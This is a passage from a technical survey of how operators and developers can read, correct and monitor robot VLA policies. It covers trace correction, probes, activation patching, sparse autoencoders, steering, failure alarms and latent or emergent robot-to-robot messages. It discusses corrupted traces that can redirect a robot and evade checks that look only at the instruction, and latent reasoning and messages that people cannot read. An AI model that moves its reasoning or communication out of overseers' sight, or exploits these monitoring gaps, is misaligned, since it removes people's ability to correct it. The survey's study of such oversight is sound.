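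The correct traces came from DeepThinkVLA, which received the right instruction in a separate run and wrote a new trace for every ten steps of movement. A person couldn't type corrections that fast. If an authorised person can edit a trace, someone else with access could corrupt it, as the fall from 97.3% to 76.5% suggests. Safeguards that check only the operator's instruction would miss a corrupted trace.

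### Correcting traces while the robot works

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated the corrections with TRUST, a separate model that uses the camera images and the unfinished trace to estimate the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate is too low, TRUST raises the probability of the more promising tokens among the ten most likely next ones. The VLA's network stays the same. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether traces were correct in the training data and in the tests.

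TRUST made traces more accurate in driving and in manipulation, but only the driving improved:

| | Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | DeepThinkVLA (manipulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 75.9% → 90.0% of traces | 69.3% → 90.2% of claims about whether the arm holds an object |
| Result | Collisions in difficult scenes: 15.33% → 10.67% | Task success: 78.86% → 78.26% |

In the 300 difficult driving scenes, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 simulated scenes, they fell from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant. By subtraction, collisions in the 588 easier scenes rose from 98 to 104. This rise may be chance, but it is no evidence that the corrections make ordinary driving safer.

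The difficult scenes were those in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Scenes chosen because one run went badly tend to go better on another run, whatever the method. Karnik and colleagues also tested a version that wrote four traces and used the one TRUST scored highest. It took about as long as TRUST and caused just as many collisions in the difficult scenes as the uncorrected car, so luck in choosing the scenes probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

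The car's behaviour also fits the text. With TRUST, statements about braking or yielding more than doubled in the difficult scenes, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled. But TRUST slows decisions. Each took about 2.27 seconds, roughly 81% longer than Alpamayo needs without it, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres in that time.

DeepThinkVLA's arm, by contrast, often did not follow its written reasoning. When the uncorrected trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not noticeably move in the rest. Some of the stillness may be harmless, since the arm may still have been on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are harder to excuse. TRUST changed the outcome of 145 of the 1,509 attempts, turning 77 successes into failures and only 68 failures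 into successes.

### Why the two manipulation studies differ

Trinh and colleagues found that text could redirect the same model family that hardly benefited from TRUST, possibly because object names affect the arm's actions but claims about whether it is holding something do not. A name can determine which of several objects the arm approaches. The wrist camera usually shows whether the gripper is empty, so the policy can work without that information from the text.

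This can't be the full explanation, because Karnik and colleagues also changed the object names in some traces. The arm succeeded in 87% of 100 attempts with the wrong names, 86% with its original text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance.

The tasks and instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the arm could still identify the right object from it. They also used four groups of tasks, and in three of them the robot can mostly tell what to do from the scene. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped object names in reasoning traces on the original versions of the same four groups. Success fell by 19.3 points in the group where only language identifies the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three. Those smaller losses would easily go undetected in a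 test with 100 attempts.

Text therefore seems to matter most when it contains information the policy can't get from the image or the instruction. If B worked like DeepThinkVLA, correcting the name of its destination might redirect it, especially if the original instruction was vague, but correcting a false claim that its arm was holding a beam probably wouldn't help.

### Choosing actions that match the plan

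If a policy doesn't reliably follow its own text, software can filter out the actions that don't match. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, start from a common kind of failure in which the plan is right but the movement is wrong. The model writes "pick up the soup", for instance, and the arm picks up the cream cheese. Their method has four steps:

1. The VLA writes the next step of its plan.
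2. It generates up to ten different sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The filter makes the robot's movements depend on the text, since a different written step would let different movements through. Inside the network, the text may not have had this effect. With the largest training set, the filter raised success on familiar tasks from 89% to 97%, and on new combinations of familiar skills from 38% to 53%. When the background and camera angle changed, the filter raised success from 25% to 45%.

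All these tests took place in simulation, where the method could try each movement in a copy of the test environment, so its predictions were nearly perfect. In a real building, B would need a learned model to predict what happens when it pushes past a beam, and that model could be wrong. The filter also doesn't check whether the plan is sound, so if B writes "enter the west corridor" and the corridor is blocked, the filter still helps B try to enter it.

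Checking also takes time. The average time for each step of movement rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. These averages include some longer waits. Each GPT-4o check took 7 to 10 seconds, although it ran in the background while the VLA generated the remaining candidates. A slow check could use up half of the operator's twenty seconds.

### The delay from writing

Written reasoning slows a robot down because the model generates tokens one at a time. Zawalski and colleagues started from a VLA that produced 7 tokens for each action, and their version produced about 350. Keeping each plan for five steps before rewriting it made the robot 24% faster without reducing its success in a small test. But the plan on the operator's screen may no longer match the scene by the time it is rewritten.

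Two more recent studies each timed the same model with and without text. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested tabletop tasks and driving, and *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) reports on a model for robot arms. The figures are milliseconds until an action is ready:

| Test | No reasoning | Written trace first | Reasoning without the wait for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, tabletop tasks | 147 | 495 | 147 |
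| Lu and colleagues, driving | 127 | 269 | 127 |
| *DualCoT-VLA* | 76 | 3,184 | 83 |

The models and set-ups differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In the tabletop tests, the robot needed a new set of movements every 250 milliseconds, and the version that wrote out its reasoning first could not produce them that quickly. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel more than three metres before acting on a camera image.

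### Learning to write without using the text

TacitVLA avoids the delay because it can act without writing its reasoning first. It learns to write traces during training, but the part that produces movements doesn't receive them as input. On tabletop tasks with altered scenes and instructions, TacitVLA succeeded 72.9% of the time. A version that wrote first and used the text scored 73.5%, and one that never learned to write scored 67.6%. The driving results followed a similar pattern, with respective scores of 52.5%, 52.3% and 46.4%.

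In these tests, the benefit came from learning to write the text rather than from using it. Practice in describing scenes and plans improves the network's internal representation, and the part that produces movements uses that representation. Lu and colleagues point out that a model writes its trace from the same information it already has when choosing an action, so the text provides extra computation but no new facts.

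A correction is different because a person or a system such as TRUST may notice something the model missed. A policy built like TacitVLA cannot use a corrected trace for its current movement. It could still write a trace while the robot moves, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this might help people interpret safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. However, the trace an operator read would not have influenced the movement she was watching.

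Text remained essential in tasks that required memory. In one, the robot has to press a button a certain number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. TacitVLA writes down each step while the arm is moving and reads the list before later movements. It succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the version without the list. An operator can read such a list, and the policy depends on it, though it records only what the robot attempted.

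### Reasoning in numbers

Other developers keep a reasoning stage but replace the words with latent vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning a person cannot read directly. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes training that begins with written steps and gradually moves the reasoning into latent vectors, so the finished model does not write out its reasoning. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) reports a model of this kind that took 144 milliseconds per action and succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 92 milliseconds and 91.2% for a simpler policy without reasoning. When the model had to reason in writing within the same time as the latent version, it cut its text short and its success rate fell sharply.

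In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) give an argument for latent reasoning besides speed, which is that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "pick up the cup" covers many short bursts of motion and gives little guidance about the next one. Their model produces a set of latent "thoughts" and uses them to generate several bursts. On two real robots, it raised the average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5, an established VLA. Since π0.5 is a different model, these gains don't establish that latent thoughts work better than written ones.

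Their training also requires a second copy of the model to act on the first copy's thoughts. This makes the thoughts usable by another network but not readable by people. If B reasoned this way and confused the storeroom with the plant room, the operator would have no text in which to notice or correct the mistake.

Probes can recover some of the lost information. *Think Less, Act Early* used probes and found that its model's latent vectors encode geometry, the state of the movement and progress through the task. But engineers have to choose in advance what a probe looks for, while a written trace can mention a survivor in the doorway even if nobody built a probe for survivors.

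## Finding the causes of an action inside a learned policy

Suppose B stops at a dark, blocked corridor and its policy writes no reasoning trace. To find out whether the rubble or the darkness made it stop, engineers have to examine its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A VLA passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and, in many models, every movement the robot is about to make. Engineers have four main tools for studying these numbers:

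| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Recorded activations, labelled with a known fact | An estimate of that fact | Correlation |
| Activation replacement | Activations from one run, inserted into another | A changed movement, or no change | Cause |
| Sparse autoencoder | Recorded activations without labels | Candidate features | Correlation, until someone alters a feature |
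| Steering | A chosen feature or direction, and a strength | A changed movement, or no change | Cause |

### Probes

The simplest probe multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results. If two of B's activations, h₁ and h₂, tracked its intended speed, the probe might be

speed = 3h₁ + 4h₂

With h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.05, the probe gives a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Engineers fit the weights using recorded activations and known speeds, then test them on held-out recordings. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used such probes to read robot states and actions inside four VLAs.

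An accurate probe shows that the network contains a piece of information, but the policy may not use it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that probes could identify the type of instruction a VLA had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

To test for a cause, engineers can erase the part of the activations that a probe reads. Grant and colleagues did this with probes for π0.5's movements, and the robot then failed its tasks. This failure is weak evidence of a cause, because many kinds of disturbance make a policy fail. Engineers learn more by inserting activations that should produce one particular movement and checking whether the robot makes it.

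### Inserting one task's activations into another

π0.5 has two parts. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the next 50 movements. Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations while a simulated robot completed one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and a different instruction, and at every step overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers with the recorded numbers.

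If the recorded activations encoded "pick up the bowl", the policy might search for a bowl in the new scene. If they encoded "move to this position and close the gripper", the arm would go to where the bowl had been in the original scene.

Grant and colleagues compared each movement with the movements from normal runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(movement, old task) − cos(movement, new task)

The cosine is 1 when two movements have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They counted a Δ above 0.05 as following the old task and treated values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. By this measure, π0.5 reproduced the old movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The other models varied:

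| Model | Followed the old task, ties excluded | Ties included | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The figures with ties for X-VLA and GR00T use the gripper's velocity, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. SmolVLA followed the old task 78.6% of the time when the activations went into its action expert and 25.6% when they went into its vision-language model, a large difference that its average doesn't show.

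Inserting random numbers of the same overall size also made π0.5 fail, but its movements were closer to the old task in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would predict. So the content of the activations produced the old movement. However, the 99.6% figure overstates how exactly the arm retraced its path. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, 87% were closer to the old task's path.

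### The arm that went to an empty spot

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They swapped activations between two of the tasks, stacking two blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. The arm followed the task the inserted activations came from in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy and did something else only after failing to grasp it. Without inserted activations, it never switched tasks.

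They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper once and released there. If the spot was empty, the gripper closed on air, and if another block was there, the arm picked up that block instead.

If the policy had been using the activations to recognise the object, the arm should have followed the object to its new position, which was clearly visible to the cameras. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to coordinates in the workspace.

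This is a reasonable interpretation of what the activations contain, but it is less informative about how π0.5 normally behaves. Once the expert's last two layers are overwritten, the camera images can barely influence the movement. π0.5 generates movements by refining random numbers, and when Grant and colleagues also reused the original random numbers in simulation, the robot's commands matched the recording exactly. The test is therefore close to playing back recorded commands, which would miss a moved object however well the policy could recognise it. Without inserted activations, the arm did reach for the object in its new position.

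Other results are better evidence about normal behaviour. In a benchmark that moves objects from their usual places, π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. Both results fit a policy that relies heavily on remembered positions. Those positions might be relative to the rest of the scene rather than fixed in the workspace. Grant and colleagues did not move the whole scene together, which would have tested this.

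### How changed instructions affect the network

Object names have little effect on where the arm goes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi studied which words matter in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction.

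To find where a change took effect, they restored the original activations in one layer at a time:

effect of a layer = error with that layer restored − error with the changed instruction

The error is the difference between the movement the model predicts and the one in the demonstration. Measuring the effect of replacing a layer's activations takes a separate run for each layer, so the researchers first estimated every layer's effect at once from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each activation would alter the error. They then checked some of the estimates by replacing the activations. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5, so the estimates for π0.5 were almost useless as a guide to which layers mattered.

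Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to synonyms, general words or absent objects. If B also reacted little to absent objects, it might set off towards something else when the operator asked it to fetch a stretcher that wasn't there.

This agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding that object names matter little. Both studies also found that removing the instruction matters, and Grant and colleagues found that how much it matters depends on the scene. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of attempts where the visible objects suggested the task, but in only 5.8% where one scene allowed several tasks. With the correct instruction, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in both cases.

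However, the studies measure different things. Grant and colleagues let the robot act and recorded whether it succeeded. Wulff and Cangelosi compared predicted movements with recorded ones, so a change they detected might not have affected the outcome. They also kept comparing predictions with the original demonstration after changing the instruction, so a model that correctly obeyed "right" instead of "left" would appear to make a large error. The strong reaction to direction words shows that these words influence the movement, but not that the models understand them.

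### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what engineers look for. Looking at single activations doesn't solve this, because a network usually spreads one quantity over many numbers and uses each number for many quantities. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the quantities without being told what they are. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

where b is a constant, each u is a fixed direction and each α is how strongly that direction is present. There are more directions than numbers in x, but training limits how many the autoencoder uses at once, so almost every α is zero. Each direction is a candidate feature. In B's network, one feature might be active when rubble is in view and another when the scene is dark.

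Someone still has to work out what the features mean. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIND, a method that names features from a fixed list of facts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature keeps its name only if the fact is true almost every time the feature is active, including in recordings not used to choose the name.

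A name that passes this test shows only that the feature correlates with the movement. To test for a cause, Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the robot moved. In a VLA called OpenVLA, the arm then moved as the feature's name predicted in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, up from at most 25%. Earlier research had found that most features in VLAs were memorised, meaning they were active in only a few scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging the activations for all the image patches and words before training the autoencoder.

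### Accurate reconstructions that break the robot

Grant and colleagues showed that averaging activations can lose much of the information a robot needs to act. They trained one set of autoencoders on the activations for each of π0.5's 50 upcoming movements separately, and another on the average of all 50. They then replaced the network's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction. The robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 81.3% with the separate reconstructions and to 3.3% with the averaged ones, even though the autoencoders reproduced more than 95% of the variation in their training data.

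For example, suppose B is about to turn left and then right, and the network represents these turns as −1 and +1, which average to 0. An autoencoder can reproduce that 0 perfectly, but if B receives 0 for both turns, it drives straight into the wall. In π0.5, averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

Averaging was about as harmful in OpenVLA-OFT, made almost no difference in SmolVLA and gave better results than separate reconstructions in X-VLA. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activations instead of replacing them with the reconstruction, and added only the autoencoder's edit, the collapse disappeared in the three models they tested this way, which did not include π0.5. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot still works, so developers should check that too.

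Switching off a feature can also be misleading. Depending on the model, switching off a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs. Several features often carry the same information, so a feature can matter even if the robot succeeds without it.

### Steering speed and height

Steering uses the same kinds of changes to get a behaviour that someone wants. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without training an autoencoder. They used the fact that part of each layer adds up the contributions of many units:

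output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

Here f is how active a unit is for the current input, and w is a fixed list of numbers that the unit contributes. Because VLAs are built from language models, researchers can translate each w into the words it makes more likely. Häon and colleagues picked units associated with words such as "slow" or "fast" and replaced their f with a fixed value. In simulation, doing this to the "fast" units made the gripper move 28% further on average than doing it to the "slow" units.

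They then tested a UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5. For the height test, they trained the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The toy was lifted to a low, medium or high level, but the instruction was always the same. Over ten attempts per setting, raising the activity of six "low" units produced the lowest lifts, while raising the activity of the "high" units made little difference. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

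The speed test used a toy seal and gave a similar result. "Slow" units produced the smallest movements, and "fast" units hardly changed them. But in this test the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated the movements the steered policy would have made at each step. The test shows that steering changed the proposed movements, but not that a steered arm could finish the task slowly and safely. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of units may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

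*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a gentler approach, which makes the smallest change that gives a probe the desired reading. For a probe with weights w, the change is

change = (desired reading − current reading) × w / |w|²

To lower B's speed reading from 0.5 to 0.25, the software would subtract 0.03 from h₁ and 0.04 from h₂. This guarantees the new reading, but B will slow down only if its policy uses h₁ and h₂.

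### What an operator could use live

An operator with twenty seconds can't inspect features, but she could respond to an alarm based on them. *SAFE* (2025) found that a VLA's activations during failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed, so one detector could cover many tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe called VLA-TuG on the moments before failures, so that people or software would have time to intervene. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp.

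The probe took 6.8 seconds to train on one graphics card and adds 0.12 milliseconds to a decision that takes 54 milliseconds. Labelling the training data with Gemini cost less than $50.

Its accuracy depends on how familiar the task is. Podolinsky and colleagues scored it by the average share of failures it caught in time as they allowed the false-alarm rate to rise from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20%:

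| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 67–75% | 39–48% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% |

A damaged building would be more like a new task than a familiar one, and on new tasks the real-robot result is only slightly better than random.

Engineers can also specify a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate. The method then finds an alarm threshold that should meet both, or reports that it can't. It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the target. When it did find one, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases. Failing to find a threshold is still a useful result, because developers learn before release that the alarm isn't good enough.

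Even if both limits hold, the meaning of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of runs that fail, β is the minimum detection rate and α is the maximum false-alarm rate. Suppose α is 20% and β is 60%. If half of B's runs fail, as they might in a test designed to produce failures, at least 75% of alarms are real. If only 5% fail, the guarantee drops to 14%, so most alarms could be false.

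Collecting failures for training is another obstacle for a search robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes an alarm that needs no examples of failure, because it detects activations unlike those in the training data and successive plans that are inconsistent with each other.

MIND's named features could make an alarm more informative. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the alarm would indicate that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. On π0.5, MIND's alarm scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of failing and successful runs. The alarm correctly identifies the features that triggered it, but those features may be symptoms of the failure rather than its cause.

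Live steering is less developed. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated it with an alarm that paused the robot and software that nudged the arm towards the right object or place before the policy resumed. This rescued some attempts, but they did not measure how often the nudges work or make things worse.

Saving the numbers that VLA-TuG reads could also help investigators, because engineers could run new probes on them after an accident. VLA-TuG reads 6,144 numbers every 0.4 seconds in simulation, which would take about 5.3 gigabytes a day to store at four bytes each. However, those numbers are averages over image patches and words, so they may lack the details an investigator needs.

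### What developers can do before release

Developers have more time and can run the same scene repeatedly. They can move an object a few centimetres, change one word of the instruction, or replace the activations of one layer, then see what the robot does. Grant and colleagues offer rules for locating a fault in models with separate parts. A robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a problem in its action expert, while one that never commits to a movement probably has a problem in its vision-language model. These rules come largely from faults the researchers introduced themselves, and natural faults may be harder to trace to one part.

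An experiment by Grant and colleagues supports the idea that the vision-language model selects the goal. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to an early layer of that model. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 when they added a random direction and 139 when they gave the real instruction. A developer could use such a test to check whether a failure came from a wrong goal or a wrong movement.

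The amount of computing needed depends on how much developers want to know. Wulff and Cangelosi ran their study on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 A100 hours and more than 420,000 episodes across six models, and stored 4.3 terabytes of activations. Testing a single policy before release should take much less computing. But the developer needs access to the network's internal numbers, which a company that rents a VLA through a cloud service may not have.

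Most of the evidence comes from robot arms doing short tasks on simulated or real tables. Grant and colleagues' physical test covered one model and one pair of tasks. B would have to drive through dust, deal with collapsing surfaces and react to people. A feature that reliably indicates "object grasped" on a clean table might indicate something else in those conditions. Häon and colleagues found that a unit's meaning can shift between models and tasks. After each software update, developers would need to recheck that the probes and named features still match their descriptions on the operator's screen.

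## Messages between robots and ways to make them readable

Even if a feature in B's network were correctly labelled, the operator could not tell from it what A had sent to B. Robots often exchange lists of numbers that one network produces and another processes, and no person has to choose what the numbers mean.

### A basic model of robot messages

Researchers usually describe a team like A and B with two functions. At each step t, robot i observes part of the scene, sends a message and acts:

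message: m_i(t) = f(o_i(t))

action: a_i(t) ~ π(o_i(t), m_j(t − 1))

Here o_i is the robot's own observation, m_j is its partner's message, which arrives one step late, and π is the robot's policy. The ~ means the policy can choose among actions at random. The function f determines what A puts in a message, and π determines what B does with it, so an operator may understand one and know nothing about the other.

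The main types of message differ in content, size and readability:

| Type | Example from A | Typical size | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or plan | "At (4, 7), going to (4, 9)" | A few numbers | Everything, but it describes A rather than the rubble |
| Fixed code | 1 = west corridor blocked, 0 = east | One bit or more | Everything, with the code book |
| Emergent signal | Symbol 17 | One symbol or a few numbers | Nothing until someone works out how the robots use it |
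| Human language | "Rubble west" | A few bits per word | The words, if the robots use them in the usual sense |
| Latent vector | 64 numbers | Tens to thousands of numbers | Only the facts that someone has built a probe for |

Emergent signals are ones that agents invent during training because the signals help them complete a task.

Suppose rubble blocks either the west or the east corridor, with equal probability, and B must choose between them. A is parked where it can see both. A's coordinates are the same whichever corridor is blocked, so after receiving them B still has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A single bit from the fixed code would tell B which corridor is clear. If A were moving, its coordinates might also help. For example, if A drove into the west corridor and came straight back out, B could guess that the corridor was blocked, although A might have turned round for another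 reason.

### Sharing what a robot sees

In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) tested almost exactly this choice in simulation. A barrier has two corridors, and a hazard is placed in one of them at random. A stationary scout can see the hazard. A second robot, the navigator, has to reach the other side but can't see the hazard when it chooses a corridor.

The training has two stages. First, an encoder learns to compress each camera image into a latent vector of 64 numbers. It trains on 204,800 images from random driving, without labels or rewards, by predicting the next image's vector from the current vector and the robot's movement. The engineers then freeze the encoder, so it no longer changes, and give both robots the same copy.

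In the second stage, the navigator learns by trial and error to use the scout's vector. A small network reads the message and picks a corridor, and a fixed controller drives the robot through it. The navigator gets a reward for arriving and a penalty for crossing the hazard, but it gets no explanation of what the 64 numbers mean.

Wang and colleagues added two numbers for the scout's relative position to every message. They padded the shorter messages to the same length, so that only the content differed:

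| Content | Numbers sent | Correct corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 66 | 99.7% |
| One bit naming the blocked corridor | 66 | 98.8% |
| Camera image | 12,290 | 81.9% |
| No message content | 66 | 49.6% |
| Scout's coordinates | 66 | 48.4% |
| Scout's planned path | 66 | 47.7% |

The camera image contains all of the encoder's input and is 186 times as long, but it was less reliable. Two of its three training runs ended near 95%, and the third never did better than chance. With so few runs, the difference from the latent vector isn't statistically significant, though it is plausible that a small network with only occasional rewards learns more easily from 64 numbers than from 12,288. The factor of 186 is based on the count of numbers. If a pixel value takes one byte and a latent number takes four, the image is about 47 times as large in bytes.

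To check that the navigators were using the messages, Wang and colleagues replaced the content with zeros, random noise or a message from a different scene. The share of correct choices fell from 100% to about 50% each time.

The single bit did as well as the latent vector, so the experiment shows that a latent vector is enough for this task but not that robots need one. The vector's advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what the scout should report. For example, it might transmit information about a survivor, if the encoder happened to preserve it, while a code with entries only for west and east could not.

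A robot can also receive a perfect message and fail to use it. In earlier versions of the experiment, the navigator chose its velocity ten times a second instead of choosing a corridor once, and it succeeded only about 50% of the time even with the single-bit message. Reaching the other corridor took about 30 steps of steady sideways movement, which random exploration almost never produced. In a test with roughly the usual amount of randomness, the robot entered the other corridor in none of 128 attempts, so it had no chance to learn that the message could be useful. If B drives into rubble after receiving a correct warning, investigators should consider that it may never have learned to act on such warnings.

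### What probes can recover from a message

Before freezing the encoder, Wang and colleagues checked it with probes. One probe predicted from the vector, with 93.5% accuracy, whether the hazard was in view. Always giving the more common answer would have been 85.7% accurate. Another probe recovered the number of walls almost exactly.

They also tested a version of the encoder on a physical robot's camera. A probe correctly reported whether the hazard was present in all 102 decisions, which covered 34 placements. They had to refit the probe using 53 real images, because when fitted to simulated images it did no better than chance on real ones. The test was also easy, since a simple rule that measured the amount of red in the image got every answer right. The robot did not drive during this test.

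With such a probe, the operator's screen could show "A's message: hazard in view", but the rest of the message would remain unreadable. By one measure, the vector varied in about 44 independent ways, and the probes accounted for only a few of them. The others could represent the lighting, the angle of a wall or something that nobody thought to test. As with probes of a policy's activations, finding a fact in A's message doesn't show that B acts on it.

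Probes may be harder to maintain if the robots learn what to send while they learn to act. Astribot's *Be My Eye* (2026) describes two physical robots, each running a VLA, that exchange compressed latent vectors of their camera images. The encoder keeps learning together with the policies, unlike in *Latent Telepathy*. Errors in one robot's movements change what the other robot encodes. This should make the messages more useful to the partner, and *Be My Eye* reports substantial gains when the robots can send only a little data. But a probe fitted before this joint training might misread the messages afterwards.

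### Can people learn signals that agents invented?

Emergent signals are often much shorter than latent vectors, so they look easier to decode, but a person may learn very little from them. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), a sender network was given two photographs and sent a receiver network one symbol to identify the target. The networks succeeded at least 99% of the time when both were given the same photographs. Some senders needed only two symbols, which roughly separated living things from everything else.

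Lazaridou and colleagues then made the sender alternate between playing the game and labelling photographs with ordinary nouns. It still succeeded at the game every time, and many of its symbols took on the meanings of the nouns. When people saw the sender's word and both photographs, they picked the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They sometimes had to interpret the word loosely, as when the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

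In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could learn the agents' signals directly. In their game, a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who can send one signal about their location. A person played one role and a trained agent played the other. The agents had invented nine signals, each for a different patch of the grid, with similar signals for nearby patches. The screen displayed similar signals close together. A comparison group used signals with no such pattern.

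The 76 participants and their partners needed an average of 12.74 steps with the patterned signals and 13.64 with the others. The improvement came from the games in which the person was the child and chose the signal (13.09 steps versus 14.54). When the person was the parent and interpreted the agent's signal, the difference was not significant. This is discouraging for operators, who would mostly read robots' signals rather than send them.

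Karten and colleagues also studied how often agents should send messages. Another 126 people drove a simulated car through a junction without seeing the other cars. Software translated the agents' signals into warning triangles on a map, so nobody had to learn the signals. People got through safely in 74.6% of attempts when the agents sent a message at every step, 80.1% when they sent about half as many and 79.1% when they sent about 30% as many. Too many messages may make driving less safe, even when people can read them.

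### Extracting rules from messages

Software can do some of the decoding. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for symbols that always accompany a known property of the scene. For example, suppose A sends these messages:

| Scene | Messages |
|---|---|
| West corridor blocked | 7-2-5, 7-2-9 |
| East corridor blocked | 7-4-5, 7-4-1 |

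The method has four steps:

1. Group the messages by a property, such as which corridor is blocked.
2. In each group, find the positions where the symbol never changes. Here these are the first and second positions.
3. If several positions change together, treat them as one combined pattern.
4. Discard positions that are the same in every group. The 7 never changes, so it says nothing about the corridors.

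Under the remaining rule, a 2 in the second position means "west blocked" and a 4 means "east blocked". The third position is still unexplained.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied this to agents that described pictures of two simple shapes in messages of ten symbols. For one set of agents, the symbols in seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three indicated certain shapes and whether they were filled in, but no pattern showed how the shapes were arranged. The method revealed something the agents had failed to communicate, and an engineer could use it to discover that A never reports which side of a corridor is blocked.

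The method worked less well on photographs because the agents' symbols no longer had separate meanings. A whole sequence might stand for one thing, such as skateboarding. A person would have to learn such a code one message at a time and would not understand a new message. The agents were nevertheless more accurate with photographs, picking the right one about 95% of the time, compared with 24–36% for the pictures of shapes.

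Rule extraction also requires labels for every property someone wants to find. If nobody has labelled which scenes contain survivors, the software can't determine that a symbol means "survivor". Automatic translation of emergent signals into English needs less labelling, but *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports that the translations sometimes contain invented details. An invented detail could be worse for an operator than an untranslated symbol.

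### Coordination without shared meaning

If A and B always coordinate successfully, it is natural to assume that a signal means the same thing to both of them. It might not. Suppose they take turns scouting and have developed the following habits:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends when the west corridor is blocked | X | Y |
| Sends when the east corridor is blocked | Y | X |
| Goes east on receiving | Y | X |
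| Goes west on receiving | X | Y |

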